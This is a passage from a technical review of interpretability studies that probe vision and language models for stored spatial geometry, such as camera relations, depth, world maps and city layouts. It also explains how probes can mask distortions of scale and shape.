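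Someone who knows the cameras' focal lengths and image centres from calibration can reject the 50-pixel shift. But calibration doesn't reveal how far apart the cameras are, so the overall scale remains unknown. A corridor twice as large, photographed by cameras twice as far apart, produces the same two pictures.

Bratulić and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes on every layer to predict F, using one set of computer-generated objects and three sets of real photographs. They measured error as the approximate distance, in pixels, between matching points and their epipolar lines. In VGGT and DA3, the error dropped suddenly around layers 12 to 14. In DUSt3R, it was already low in the early layers of the decoder, which combines the two views. Linear probes showed the same trends with higher errors.

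A further check suggests that the probes had found real geometry. All the epipolar lines in one photograph must cross at a single point, so the smallest singular value of a true fundamental matrix is zero. Training did not enforce this, but in the best layers the smallest value was only about 0.00025 times the largest.

These results show that the activations contain the relation between the two cameras. Because F depends only on the cameras, the results are compatible with any projective distortion of the scene, and even with activations that store no depths. For VGGT and DA3, the probes take only the camera token as input, a vector that each network computes for each view.

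Bratulić and colleagues also disabled attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that pass information between image patches. Disabling just four heads that matched corresponding points, all in one layer of VGGT, severely damaged the fundamental matrix calculated from the network's camera outputs. VGGT therefore relies on those heads to relate the two views. But the researchers again measured the damage by the distance of points from their lines, which a change in overall scale would not have affected.

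### Camera motion

Camera pose is a camera's position and orientation. Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *SeeSE3*, asked whether image networks organise their activations by rigid motion, meaning rotation and movement without any change of shape. If they do, the same step forward should produce the same change in the relevant part of the activation, wherever the camera starts. For two frames of a video with activations z₁ and z₂, this means that

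ΔP ≈ W(z₂ − z₁)

where ΔP holds three numbers for movement and three for rotation, and W is a single matrix for the whole scene.

The raw activations failed this test. The highest R² across 18 networks was 0.09, and DINOv2 scored −0.28. Chen and colleagues then added an adapter, a small nonlinear network that transforms each activation before the subtraction. With the adapter, DINOv2 reached an R² of about 0.61 to 0.65 on three indoor scenes from the ScanNet dataset, while raw pixels still scored below zero.

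Chen and colleagues conclude that the networks contain a representation of space that a simple adapter can unroll. But the adapter learns from the true camera motions, so its success shows only that the information is accessible. The raw test's failure is better evidence about the stored geometry, because W could have corrected the activations if they were just a stretched or sheared copy of camera motion.

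The three scenes also make the method look better than it typically is. Across 707 ScanNet scenes, DINOv2's R² was positive in only 31% and above 0.3 in only 3%. Chen and colleagues attribute many of the failures to short or poor recordings, and all ten scenes in a cleaner dataset gave a positive R² with at least one network.

Rotation was much easier to recover than distance travelled. Chen and colleagues tried 3,328 adapter settings on DINOv2, and R² was positive for rotation in 88% of them but for distance in only 27%. A pixel's shift doesn't depend on depth when the camera rotates, but when the camera moves sideways, the shift depends on the ratio of the distance moved to the depth, which again leaves the scale undetermined.

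This ambiguity can't fully explain the difficulty. The adapters were trained on the first 80% of each recording and tested on the rest, so they could learn a room's size from the training frames. For the same reason, even a good score for length within one room would not show that the network itself represents metres. New rooms are a harder test. After training on 200 rooms, adapters had a positive R² in about half of 31 unseen rooms, although this score combines rotation with movement.

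Chen and colleagues also used a less demanding measure that requires no trained probe. For each frame, they counted how many of the ten frames with the most similar activations were also among the ten with the nearest camera poses. The overlap was about 38% for DINOv2. They then trained 25 versions of DINOv2 on a single video of a walk through a city. Four identical training runs all had an overlap of about 38%, but their R² with the adapter ranged from 0.08 to 0.35. Networks can therefore have similar overlap and still differ considerably in how well a probe recovers the motion between views.

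### Point positions

Point positions determine more of the geometry than any other target, but researchers usually remove the scale before scoring them. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared seven networks, including four video generators. A probe used the activations for four frames to predict the position of every visible point, the depth of every pixel and the pose of each camera. The table gives results for four of the networks on DL3DV, a set of videos of large, cluttered scenes. The second figure in each cell comes from a repeat with a probe half as wide.

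| Network | Point error | Depth error | Camera score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (single images) | 2.814 / 3.344 | 0.534 / 0.623 | 0.245 / 0.163 |
| V-JEPA (video, trained without labels) | 1.576 / 1.707 | 0.613 / 0.657 | 0.558 / 0.505 |
| Fast3R (3D reconstruction) | 1.379 / 1.551 | 0.514 / 0.572 | 0.637 / 0.549 |
| WAN2.1-14B (video generator) | 1.051 / 1.317 | 0.323 / 0.374 | 0.660 / 0.567 |

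WAN2.1-14B did best on all three measures, with the lowest errors and the highest camera scores, except that Fast3R was slightly ahead on a set of object videos that had been part of Fast3R's training data.

The ranking of DINOv2 and V-JEPA depends on the target. DINOv2 is better on depth but much worse on points and cameras. It processes each frame separately, so the probe alone had to work out how the frames fit together. A study that tested only depth would have ranked DINOv2 higher, even though V-JEPA's activations are much more useful for placing points in a shared space.

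The smaller probe did not change any ranking in the table. It raised the point error of WAN2.1-14B by 25% and that of V-JEPA by 8%, so the sizes of the gaps between models depend partly on the probe. Even the smaller probe had four transformer layers, enough to do substantial geometric computation itself.

None of the three scores measures absolute scale. Huang and colleagues normalised the size of each scene and aligned the predicted points with the reference points before measuring the error. The camera score counts errors in rotation and direction of travel, but not in distance travelled. The results are still evidence against distortions whose shape varies unpredictably from scene to scene, such as a variable stretch in depth, because alignment can't remove a stretch.

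The reference points came from VGGT, which Huang and colleagues ran on all the frames of each video. A network that shared VGGT's distortions would score better than one that was right where VGGT was wrong. *ERA* (2026), which describes a robot navigation system, gives some idea of the size of these distortions. On 316 simulated frames, VGGT's depths had an average error of 3.3% when the researchers gave each frame its ideal scale, so the shape was good, at least in those scenes.

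Scale was the main weakness. VGGT leaves it unknown, so the navigation system estimated it, mainly from the camera's known height above the ground, and the average error rose to 16.7%. With ideal scaling, VGGT was slightly more accurate than DA3, the other source of depth, which had an average error of 4.0%. In actual use, DA3 was clearly more accurate, with an average error of 11.0%.

In *Understanding multi-view transformers*, Stary, Gaubil and colleagues (2025) used probes to follow point positions through the layers of a version of DUSt3R. DUSt3R outputs a point map, which gives a 3D position for every pixel in both photographs, measured from the first camera. The researchers gave each probe only one image patch at a time so that it could not solve the task by itself. They trained the probes on 100,000 computer-generated images of building interiors and tested them on 1,000 pairs from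 other scenes.

The first view was already well formed before the decoder began. The second view moved into place during decoding, after one block for an easy pair of photographs and after several for a pair taken from nearly opposite sides. Self-attention layers, which pass information among patches of the same photograph, produced most of the improvement in the second view's own shape. Cross-attention layers, which bring in information from the other photograph, made that shape slightly worse as they moved matching patches towards each other.

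Stary and colleagues trained these probes with a loss that ignores scale, and they rotated, shifted and rescaled each point map before measuring its shape. The results rule out a stretch or projective distortion that varies unpredictably between scenes, but they don't rule out an overall scale that varies. They are also weak evidence about any fixed distortion, because each probe was a five-layer nonlinear network.

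In a separate test, Stary and colleagues trained probes to predict depth in metres. At the last block, the average relative error was 14.9%, compared with 3.8% for depths taken from the probed point maps. They corrected the scale and shift of the metric predictions before scoring, so wrong scale can't explain the gap. They suggest that DUSt3R's activations don't depend on scale and that this interfered with the training of the metric probe. Similarly, El Banani and colleagues found that metric training on objects produced average depths without detail. If an activation doesn't encode scale, training a probe to predict metres can make it worse at recovering the shape that the activation does encode. A researcher who tried only metres might then conclude that the network encodes depth poorly.

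Some newer reconstruction models give their output in metres. The benchmark *SpatialBench* (2026) includes three of them, MapAnything, Pi3X and a variant of DA3, and scores them without correcting the scale. Point positions in metres would be a more suitable probe target for these models than for DUSt3R or VGGT. If a probe succeeded across scenes of very different sizes, that would rule out a scale that varies unpredictably, but the probe's fit would still cancel out a fixed error in scale.

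### Human-level shape judgements

A network can also match people on a 3D task that doesn't test its distances. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, used an odd-one-out task in which two images show the same object from different viewpoints and a third shows a different object. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials with everyday objects and abstract shapes.

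Bonnen and colleagues tested VGGT without training a probe. They gave it the images in pairs and recorded the confidence value it computes along with its depth estimates. Two views of the same object should have more matching points and so produce higher confidence. They counted the image with the lowest confidence in its pairings as VGGT's choice.

VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The difference was not statistically significant. DINOv2, which provides the input to VGGT's later layers, scored 28.5% when the researchers took the image with the least similar activations as its answer. People tended to be more accurate on trials where VGGT's confidence separated the odd image more clearly, and slower on trials where the right answer emerged only in VGGT's later layers.

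The task doesn't require metric accuracy. Enlarging every object or moving it further away wouldn't change the right answer, and the scoring never used VGGT's depth values. The result does show that VGGT can relate two views of an unfamiliar object. A stretch along the line of sight could make the task harder for an observer who compared whole shapes, because it would distort the two views of one object differently. But matching points between images may be enough to find the odd one out, and that doesn't require accurate distances. People do well on the task even though they systematically misjudge depth.

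## Maps recovered from language models and trajectory models

Language models learn from text, without seeing places or measuring distances, yet a linear probe can recover a recognisable map of the world from their activations. The probe usually predicts latitude and longitude, which fully specify a place's position, so it can reveal errors that a probe for surface normals or depth order would miss. Even when the probe scores highly, the map may fail in regions left out of the probe's training data, it may place continents correctly but neighbouring towns wrongly, and its distances may come from the probe instead of the model.

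### Decoding places from their names

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, put the names of 3,527 cities into short sentences and trained probes to predict each city's coordinates from the activations of several small language models. They also tested Word2Vec, an older method that produces static word vectors like those Barenholtz probed. On cities held out at random, the average errors were roughly 2,500 to 5,000 km, so the predictions could identify the continent but little more. These errors were still much lower than those of the same probes trained on shuffled coordinates. For the nonlinear probe, the reduction was 67% for Word2Vec, 59% for the larger version of BERT and 42% for GPT-2.

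Probes were 81 to 87% accurate at predicting whether two countries share a border, compared with about 50% for guessing. Activations can therefore reveal which countries are neighbours without providing a usable map of the distances between them.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, recovered far better maps from Llama 2, whose largest version has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the 2021 study. They ran place names through the model, took the activation at the end of each name, and fitted linear probes with a ridge penalty. The table gives R² on randomly held-out places.

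| Dataset | Places | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The score falls as the area shrinks, partly because many of the New York names are obscure. Garg found that their spelling alone predicts their positions about as well as the probe does. But a map that was good between regions and poor within them would produce the same pattern.

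Nonlinear probes barely improved the scores, raising the largest model's world score from 0.911 to 0.926. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the model represents space linearly. The small improvement is weaker evidence about distances, because the bent depth scale described earlier squeezed far depths severely but lowered a linear probe's score by only about 0.02.

They also raised a more basic objection to their own result. A model might store only which country a place is in, with a separate direction in its activations for each country. A probe could weight each direction by that country's average latitude and produce a map that scored as well as Barenholtz's country averages. The arrangement of the countries would come entirely from the probe's training data.

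To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country, US state or New York borough at a time. If the countries' directions were unrelated, a probe would have no weight for a country missing from its training data, and its predictions there would be no better than chance. The error for each place was the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, leaving out the region raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16 for countries, from 0.12 to 0.19 for states and from 0.26 to 0.43 for boroughs.

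The probe therefore still recovers part of the world map in this test, but almost none of the New York map. It tended to put a held-out country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the probe memorises the conversion from the model's coordinates to human ones, which means that the distances come from the probe. Some of the misplacement could also come from the usual shrinkage of decoded maps towards their centre.

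The test doesn't rule out features that encode membership in larger regions, as they acknowledge. If a model stored the fact that Norway is in Scandinavia, a probe trained on Sweden and Denmark could place Norway approximately correctly even if the model had no finer map. Barenholtz's maps failed the harder test of predicting whole missing continents.

Latitude and longitude are also awkward targets for studying distances, because a degree of longitude is about 111 km at the equator and half that at 60° north. Even a probe that predicts degrees perfectly produces a map that is stretched east to west near the poles. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports low errors on new places both for probes trained on coordinates and for probes trained on geographic distance. It presents the distance result as the stronger evidence that language models learn the geometry of the world. But the distance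 probe was trained on true distances, so the probe, rather than the language model, could have learned the geometry.

### Why text contains a map

Word2Vec learns only from which words occur near each other, so its success suggests that these counts already contain a map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, developed this idea into a theory. Suppose that how often two place names occur together, after allowing for how common each name is, depends only on the distance between the places:

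Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ · C(dᵢⱼ)

Here Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of the two names, Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which they occur close together, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the places, and C is some function of distance.

Methods like Word2Vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate a rescaled version of these counts. If the counts for two places depend only on the distance between them, so does the dot product of their vectors. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced places, the main directions in which the vectors vary then correspond to waves across the map. When the counts fall off smoothly with distance, the directions with the most variation correspond to the longest waves, and weaker directions to shorter ones.

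A linear probe can build longitude from these waves, much as a Fourier series builds a straight line from sines. In the simplest version of the theory, where the map is a single line whose ends join up, the best probe has an R² of 0.61 with one wave, 0.83 with three and 0.94 with ten. A few waves capture the overall trend, and the others mostly add local detail. Noise should destroy this detail first, because the higher-frequency waves are weaker.

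For the 48 contiguous US states, the predicted patterns resembled those in word vectors trained on Wikipedia, in a text-embedding model and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. But in Gemma 2, the strongest pattern separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues left that pattern out of the comparison.

The theory also has a consequence for stored distances. If K(d) is the dot product of two places' vectors at distance d, the distance between the vectors is given by

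|wᵢ − wⱼ|² = 2K(0) − 2K(dᵢⱼ)

For the US states, Karkada and colleagues used a K that shrinks exponentially, to about 37% of its value for every 20° of distance. With K(0) set to 1, the formula gives these stored distances:

| True distance | Stored distance |
|---|---|
| 5° | 0.67 |
| 10° | 0.89 |
| 20° | 1.12 |
| 40° | 1.32 |

When the true distance increases eightfold, the stored distance only about doubles. A linear probe can still recover the positions by giving the weak waves larger weights, so the decoded map can be accurate even when distances are severely compressed in the activations.

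The theory suggests that stored distances will be distorted for places whose joint mentions don't track geography, but Karkada and colleagues did not test this inference on places. Réunion is an island in the Indian Ocean, but texts about French regions probably mention it alongside towns in France, so it might be stored too close to them. If two places 40° apart occurred together as often as places 10° apart normally do, their stored distance should be 0.89 instead of 1.32. Towns on opposite sides of a closed border might be stored too far apart if texts mention them together less often than is normal for their distance.

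The evidence for this kind of distortion comes from representations of time. In the Wikipedia vectors, the curve through the years from 1700 to 2020 has kinks at the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks to the many articles about those wars, which break the rule that how often two years are mentioned together depends only on the interval between them.

Large errors in stored distance should be more likely where much of a region's vocabulary is tied to somewhere else than where only one pair of places is unusual. When the counts for every pair of months were erased, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words, such as "ski", vary with the season.

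*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a probe that looks for curved features without assuming that a model encodes latitude and longitude directly. The probe searches for smooth functions of position that a linear readout can predict, and it found curved spatial features in Llama 2 for 17,381 places in the mainland United States. It needs the true positions to define those functions, so it doesn't measure stored distances independently of them.

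### The stretched map of France

Researchers can also ask a language model for coordinates, which reveals the geometry the model uses without a probe. In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (2026), Decoupes and Guille asked Llama, Mistral and Qwen models for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous municipalities in France. The most accurate model, Mistral-Small-24B, was off by 87 km on average.

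They then drew France by connecting the reported positions of towns on its borders. The outline from the smaller Mistral-7B v0.1 is much more distorted, mainly because the model had trouble producing the negative longitudes needed for places west of Greenwich. Without the minus sign, a town in Brittany at 4.5° west moves about 670 km east, while a town at 1° west moves only about 150 km. The tip of Brittany therefore ends up east of towns that should lie between it and Paris.

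Omitting the minus sign from western longitudes folds the map along the Greenwich meridian, so towns at 2° west and 2° east get the same longitude. No linear correction of the reported coordinates could undo this. But the error is in the model's answers, and its activations may still encode whether a town is east or west.

Decoupes and Guille also fitted linear probes to the models' final layers, training them on 100 of the towns and testing them on the other 900. Accuracy tended to rise with model size and fell when they compressed the models' parameters to 4 bits. Among the Llama models, it also fell after the models were trained to follow instructions. They suggest that this instruction training either made the map less linear or diluted the geographical information. A uniform stretch couldn't explain the fall, because a linear probe would cancel the stretch. Because they chose the training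 towns at random from the whole country, the test doesn't show how well the probes would do in a region with no training towns.

De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, argue that coordinate probes give only limited insight into spatial patterns. They tested whether a Mistral model's activations were similar for nearby places, using about 20,000 place names from the UK, Italy and the north-eastern United States. They found spatial patterns in the activations that were related to the places' locations.

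This method doesn't train a probe to reproduce the map, but it mostly tests which places are neighbours, and a map can keep the same places next to each other while distorting the distances between them. Some of the similarity may also come from the wording of the prompts, because each one included the place's country, province or state.

### A map learned from distances and bearings

The models in all these studies had learned about real places from enormous amounts of text. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an invented city instead, so they knew exactly what spatial information the model had received. They scattered 1,024 places over a 100 km by 100 km grid and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on sentences giving the distance and compass bearing from one place to another.

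After training on 80% of all pairs of places, the model had an average distance error of 0.11% on the remaining pairs. This doesn't test the model on unseen places, because the training data included each place's distance and bearing to about 800 others. A single distance and bearing from a known point is enough to locate a place.

The table compares the model's answers with two measurements of its activations. One uses a nonlinear probe to predict the positions of places left out of the probe's training. The other, in the last column, is the correlation between the distances between activations and the true distances, calculated without a probe.

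| Training | Error in reported distances | Average probe error | Correlation of stored and true distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, 80% of pairs | 0.11% | 1.2 km | 0.90 |
| Sentences, 60% of pairs | 0.85% | 1.3 km | 0.88 |
| Sentences, 40% of pairs | 2.63% | 2.1 km | 0.76 |
| Questions and answers only, 80% of pairs | 0.003% | 23.1 km | 0.04 |

In the first three rows, the probe's R² rounds to 1.00, but the correlation in the last column falls from 0.90 to 0.76. The stored layout became less faithful, and the probe largely corrected for this. The correlation is better evidence about stored distances than the probe's R² because it involves no fitting to the truth. Long distances could still be compressed even with a correlation of 0.90.

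The last row is more surprising, because this version of the model gave the most accurate distances but its activations contained hardly any map. Xia and colleagues explain that training only on the answers put no direct pressure on the representations of the place names in the questions. They conclude that a model can report distances accurately without a well-organised map of individual places. They read the activations for place names on their own, so the model may still work out positions elsewhere when it processes a full question. Either way, the model with the most accurate answers had the highest probe error of the four.

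In a second stage, models learned shortest routes through the city's streets from data that left out 200 places. A model that had already learned distances and bearings started its routes between those places about 5 km from the right point on average, compared with 49 km for a model without that training. It never produced an exact shortest route between them, so its map transferred only approximately. After a detour onto a random road from a route it had predicted correctly, a model chose a valid next road only 12% of the time. A model trained on Manhattan taxi journeys had the same weakness.

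### An orbit that broke into four clouds

A model can also predict positions extremely well when a linear probe recovers only a crude map from it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from Earth to the Sun, and treated each bin as a separate token. The model's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

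They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and it did badly. When they searched for formulas that described its predictions, they got a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the bins. Each bin's vector is random at the start of training, so the vectors of adjacent bins are initially no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the range, and the model has to learn from the data which bins are close together. A linear probe on the trained vectors had an R² of about 0.86 for each coordinate. When they decoded a circular orbit, the decoded points formed four clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. The map preserved roughly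 which quarter a planet was in but lost most of the detail within each quarter.

An R² of 0.86 leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn, because evenly spaced positions over a range of 100 AU have a standard deviation of about 29 AU. A map that showed only whether each coordinate was positive or negative, with every point placed in the middle of its half, would have an R² of 0.75, and one with three equal bands would have an R² of 0.89. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 AU would require an R² of about 0.99999. The errors may be smaller near the Sun, since every orbit passes through those bins and few orbits reach the outer ones.

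To find out what determines the quality of a map, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on one-dimensional sine waves. They varied the number of bins, V, and the number of training tokens, D, and found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the unexplained share by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. With 102,400 tokens, the formula gives an unexplained share of about 0.0006 for 128 bins and 0.009 for 1,024. Lengthening the bins' vectors beyond about eight numbers brought little further improvement.

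The formula doesn't extend to the orbit model. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it gives an unexplained share of about one ten-millionth, but the measured share is 0.14. Liu and colleagues tested up to 100 million tokens and found that improvement slows markedly at larger amounts of data. Their experiments are therefore more useful as evidence that fewer bins produce a better map than as an explanation of the orbit model's exact score.

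Their first remedy is to use fewer bins, although bins that are too wide make the predictions coarse. Their second is to give the model continuous coordinates, but small errors then build up as the model predicts from its own earlier predictions, often sending the planet into the Sun or off to infinity. Adding noise to the past positions during training greatly reduced this problem, and the continuous models then predicted better than the binned ones at every amount of data tested. However, the input to these models contains the true coordinates, so decoding them from the network is no longer evidence that it learned a map.

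Liu and colleagues argue that a model with a poor map can't compute gravity, because the force is proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance to the Sun. Whether a distorted map rules out the law depends on the distortion. If a map doubled every distance, every computed force would fall to a quarter, and the inverse-square law would still hold with a different constant. If it doubled only the x direction, the computed forces on two identical planets 1 AU from the Sun, one on each axis, would differ by a factor of four. Within the four clouds, the errors vary from point to point, so no single formula based on the decoded distance could give the right force.

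However, the probe tested only the vectors for individual bins. The model's predictions are far more accurate than its decoded map, so later layers may compute better positions, or the bin vectors may store them nonlinearly. Liu and colleagues mention the second possibility.

An accurate map also did not ensure that probes could recover the force accurately. When continuous models received the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When the models received only the last two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The models with the longer history nevertheless predicted future positions more accurately.

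## Testing the geometry of activations without fitting it to the truth

A linear probe undoes any stretch or shear in a network's stored map, so finding the map's shape requires a test that allows fewer corrections, or none. Xia and colleagues used such a test when they correlated stored and true distances in their invented city.

### Distances, scaling and alignment

The square on the robot's floor is 2 m on each side. If a network stores it with halved depth, the stored shape is a rectangle 2 m wide and 1 m deep. The four corners make six pairs.

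| Pairs of corners | True distance | Stored distance |
|---|---|---|
| Near edge, far edge | 2 m | 2 |
| Left side, right side | 2 m | 1 |
| The two diagonals | 2.83 m | 2.24 |

The simplest test is to correlate the stored distances with the true ones, which here gives 0.65. A network that shrank the square evenly would score 1, because correlation doesn't depend on overall scale.

Correlation is much less sensitive to a nonlinear distance scale. The theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts that long distances are severely compressed, but for places 5°, 10°, 20° and 40° apart, the correlation between predicted and true distances is still 0.95. A plot of stored against true distance would clearly show the compression.

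Multidimensional scaling takes a table of distances and searches for a layout of points that reproduces them. Given only the stored distances above, it produces a 2 by 1 rectangle, which the researcher can compare with the square. It can't recover the rectangle's orientation or whether it is a mirror image, because neither affects the distances.

Sometimes no flat layout fits. Suppose that three places lie on a straight line, 10° apart. In Karkada and colleagues' theory, the stored points for the outer two are 1.12 apart and each is 0.89 from the middle one, so the stored line bends at the middle place, forming an angle of just under 80°. The path through the middle place is exactly twice as long as one step, as it is for the real places. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue more generally, in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, that a model may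 encode a feature's own geometry in the shortest paths along a curved surface of activations, and that straight lines through the surrounding space can miss it.

A third test aligns the stored layout with the true one twice, first with a similarity transformation and then with an affine one. With both shapes centred on the same point, the corners of the square are at (±1, ±1) and those of the rectangle at (±1, ±0.5). Rotating the rectangle doesn't help, so the similarity has only one useful adjustment, a scale factor s. The squared error at each corner is

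(1 − s)² + (1 − 0.5s)²

which is smallest at s = 1.2. The aligned rectangle is 2.4 m wide and 1.2 m deep, and each corner is 0.45 m from where it should be. Over both coordinates, R² is 0.9. The affine alignment can double the depth separately, so it fits perfectly. The gap between 0.9 and 1 is the effect of the halved depth, which a probe would have hidden.

The size of this gap depends on the layout. In a corridor 2 m wide and 20 m long, position varies almost entirely in depth. A similarity alignment of the corridor with its depth halved therefore reaches an R² of 0.99, even though it makes the corridor almost 4 m wide. Noise can also produce a gap, because on a flat floor an affine map has six parameters and a similarity has only four. Scoring both alignments on held-out points guards against this.

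In a network that stores only depth, such as systems Q and R, halving the depth is a uniform rescaling, so neither a correlation nor a similarity alignment would detect it.

### The viewpoint test

All these comparisons need the true positions at some stage, but a viewer who can move around an object doesn't need them. Suppose a robot perceives depth along its line of sight as half its true value. It looks at the 2 m square from the south, then drives round and looks at it from the east.

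| Edges of the square | Length from the south | Length from the east |
|---|---|---|
| East–west | 2 m | 1 m |
| North–south | 1 m | 2 m |

The square measures 2 by 1 (east–west by north–south) when viewed from one side and 1 by 2 when viewed from the next. A rigid square doesn't change shape when a robot moves, so at least one view must be wrong.

More generally, let a stick of length L make an angle θ with the line of sight, and let the robot multiply depth by c. The stick then appears to have length

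L′ = L√(sin²θ + c²cos²θ)

When c is 0.5, a 2 m stick measures 1 m end-on, 1.58 m at 45° and 2 m side-on. The ratio of the shortest reading to the longest is c, so the test also measures the amount of compression. Wagner's observers would fail the test because they saw depth compressed by about half.

A uniform error passes the test because if the robot multiplies every distance by k, the stick has length kL from every direction. Similarities are the only linear distortions that pass. Sticks of equal length pointing in all directions from one point end on a circle, and any other linear map turns that circle into an ellipse or flattens it. To find k, the robot needs an outside standard, such as the known height of its camera above the floor or the distance at which its gripper touches the cup.

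The object also has to turn relative to the distortion. A robot that doubled all heights would pass the test if it only drove around the room, and the error would show only when somebody laid the stick on its side. Similarly, if a network halved north–south distances in a fixed map of the room, driving around the square would not reveal the distortion, so the square itself would have to rotate. A vision-language model that gave the same distance for every input would also pass, so the test needs sticks of several lengths.

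*Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated agent that corrects its own map in a similar way. The agent had no built-in knowledge of space. Whenever an object moved, it looked for an arm posture that restored the earlier reading from an eye-like sensor at the tip of its arm. To cancel a given object movement, the sensor must move the same distance from any starting posture, so the agent adjusted its map to make the corresponding internal distances equal. Its first map was a curved tube. After ten rounds of adjustment, the two-dimensional version of the map was flat and regular, and following a straight path in it moved the sensor in a straight line.

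But the object slid without turning. Sliding shows that opposite sides of a small square are equal but doesn't constrain its diagonals, so a squashed or sheared grid satisfies every constraint. Laflaquière and colleagues therefore describe the finished map as an affine transformation of the true one. The constraints don't determine absolute length either, and the simulation took its lengths from average distances between arm postures.

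### One world, seven tasks

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied how a network's training task affects the map it stores. Small transformers learned to answer questions about 5,075 real cities on a flat map. Each city appeared only as a random ID number, and the models were never given coordinates. Each of the seven training tasks leaves some properties of the map undetermined.

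| Task | Changes to the whole map that leave every answer the same |
|---|---|
| Distance between two cities; perimeter of a polygon | Shifting, rotating, reflecting |
| Area of a triangle | The same, plus any stretch or shear that preserves area |
| Angle between three cities | Any similarity |
| Compass direction, to the nearest of eight | Shifting, enlarging, shrinking |
| Whether a city lies inside the outline of others; whether two lines cross | Any affine transformation |

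Each model was trained on a single task, and all but the line-crossing model learned their task. Linear probes recovered the cities' coordinates from each of the six successful models with an R² close to 1.

For the "inside" task, this score can't be evidence that the model learned the map's proportions. Squashing the world to half its height would have left the answers unchanged, apart from rounding, so the training data contained no information about the proportions. The probe supplied them, and it also supplied the scale for the model trained on angles, since angles are the same on a map of any size.

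The activations looked very different from task to task. Park plotted them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most and uses no coordinates. The distance task gave thread-like shapes, the angle task a two-dimensional sheet, the compass task separate clusters and the inside task a diffuse cloud. The models also differed under linear CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotation and uniform scale, and even repeated runs on the same task varied substantially.

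The distance task produced the least typical geometry, even though its answers determine the whole map except for its position and orientation. Evidently, a network can have enough information to draw an accurate map without storing one. Similarly, the city model that Xia and colleagues trained only on answers gave very accurate distances but stored almost no map.

Training on several tasks made the models' activations more similar. When Park compared models trained on two or three tasks each, with no tasks in common, their average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers. In a model trained on all seven tasks, PCA alone revealed a recognisable map of the world. This map is better evidence about stored geometry than the probe scores, because PCA is not fitted to the true coordinates. However, the map's resemblance to the world is only visual and doesn't measure distance error, and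 CKA between two models would be just as high if both had squashed the map in the same way.

The shared map was also less unified than it looked. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and trained the seven-task model further on questions about them. When these questions came from tasks such as angle and compass, a probe fitted to 4,000 of the original cities placed Atlantis reasonably well. When they included the distance task, the errors were nearly ten times as large, and the new cities lay off the sheet containing the original ones. The Atlantic location did not cause these errors, because a model trained on Atlantis from the start placed it as well as anywhere else.

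### Direction words without distances

Tehenan and colleagues tested whether the geometry stored in a language model is consistent, but they did not test distances. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations, and found a direction in its activations for each relation. If the model stores ordinary space, opposite relations should have opposite directions, and the direction for "above and left" should match the sum of the directions for "above" and "left".

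The table gives results for layer 24. The angles measure how far each pair is from being exactly opposite, first in the raw activations and then after PCA reduced them to a few main components. The last column is from a further test in which Tehenan and colleagues added each direction to the model's activations and asked the model where the object was.

| Pair | Raw angle | Angle after PCA | Successful changes, out of 100 each |
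|---|---|---|---|
| Above / below | 63° | 12° | 100 / 100 |
| Left / right | 15° | 5° | 100 / 79 |
| In front / behind | 84° | 6° | 62 / 5 |

Sums followed the same pattern. For the four diagonals that combine up or down with left or right, the angle between the sum and the model's own direction for that diagonal averaged 67° in the raw activations and 6° after PCA. With all three dimensions included, the angles after PCA ranged from 4° to 34° and averaged about 20°, which is a weaker match but still far better than chance.

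PCA makes such a difference partly because it can discard whatever two opposite words have in common. Suppose "above" has the direction (1, 0.6) and "below" has (−1, 0.6). They are 62° from opposite, about as far as the real pair. If PCA keeps only the first number, they become exact opposites. The shared part may only encode that the sentence is about vertical position, in which case removing it is reasonable. But the researchers chose which part of the activations to keep, and the model's later layers receive the shared part too.

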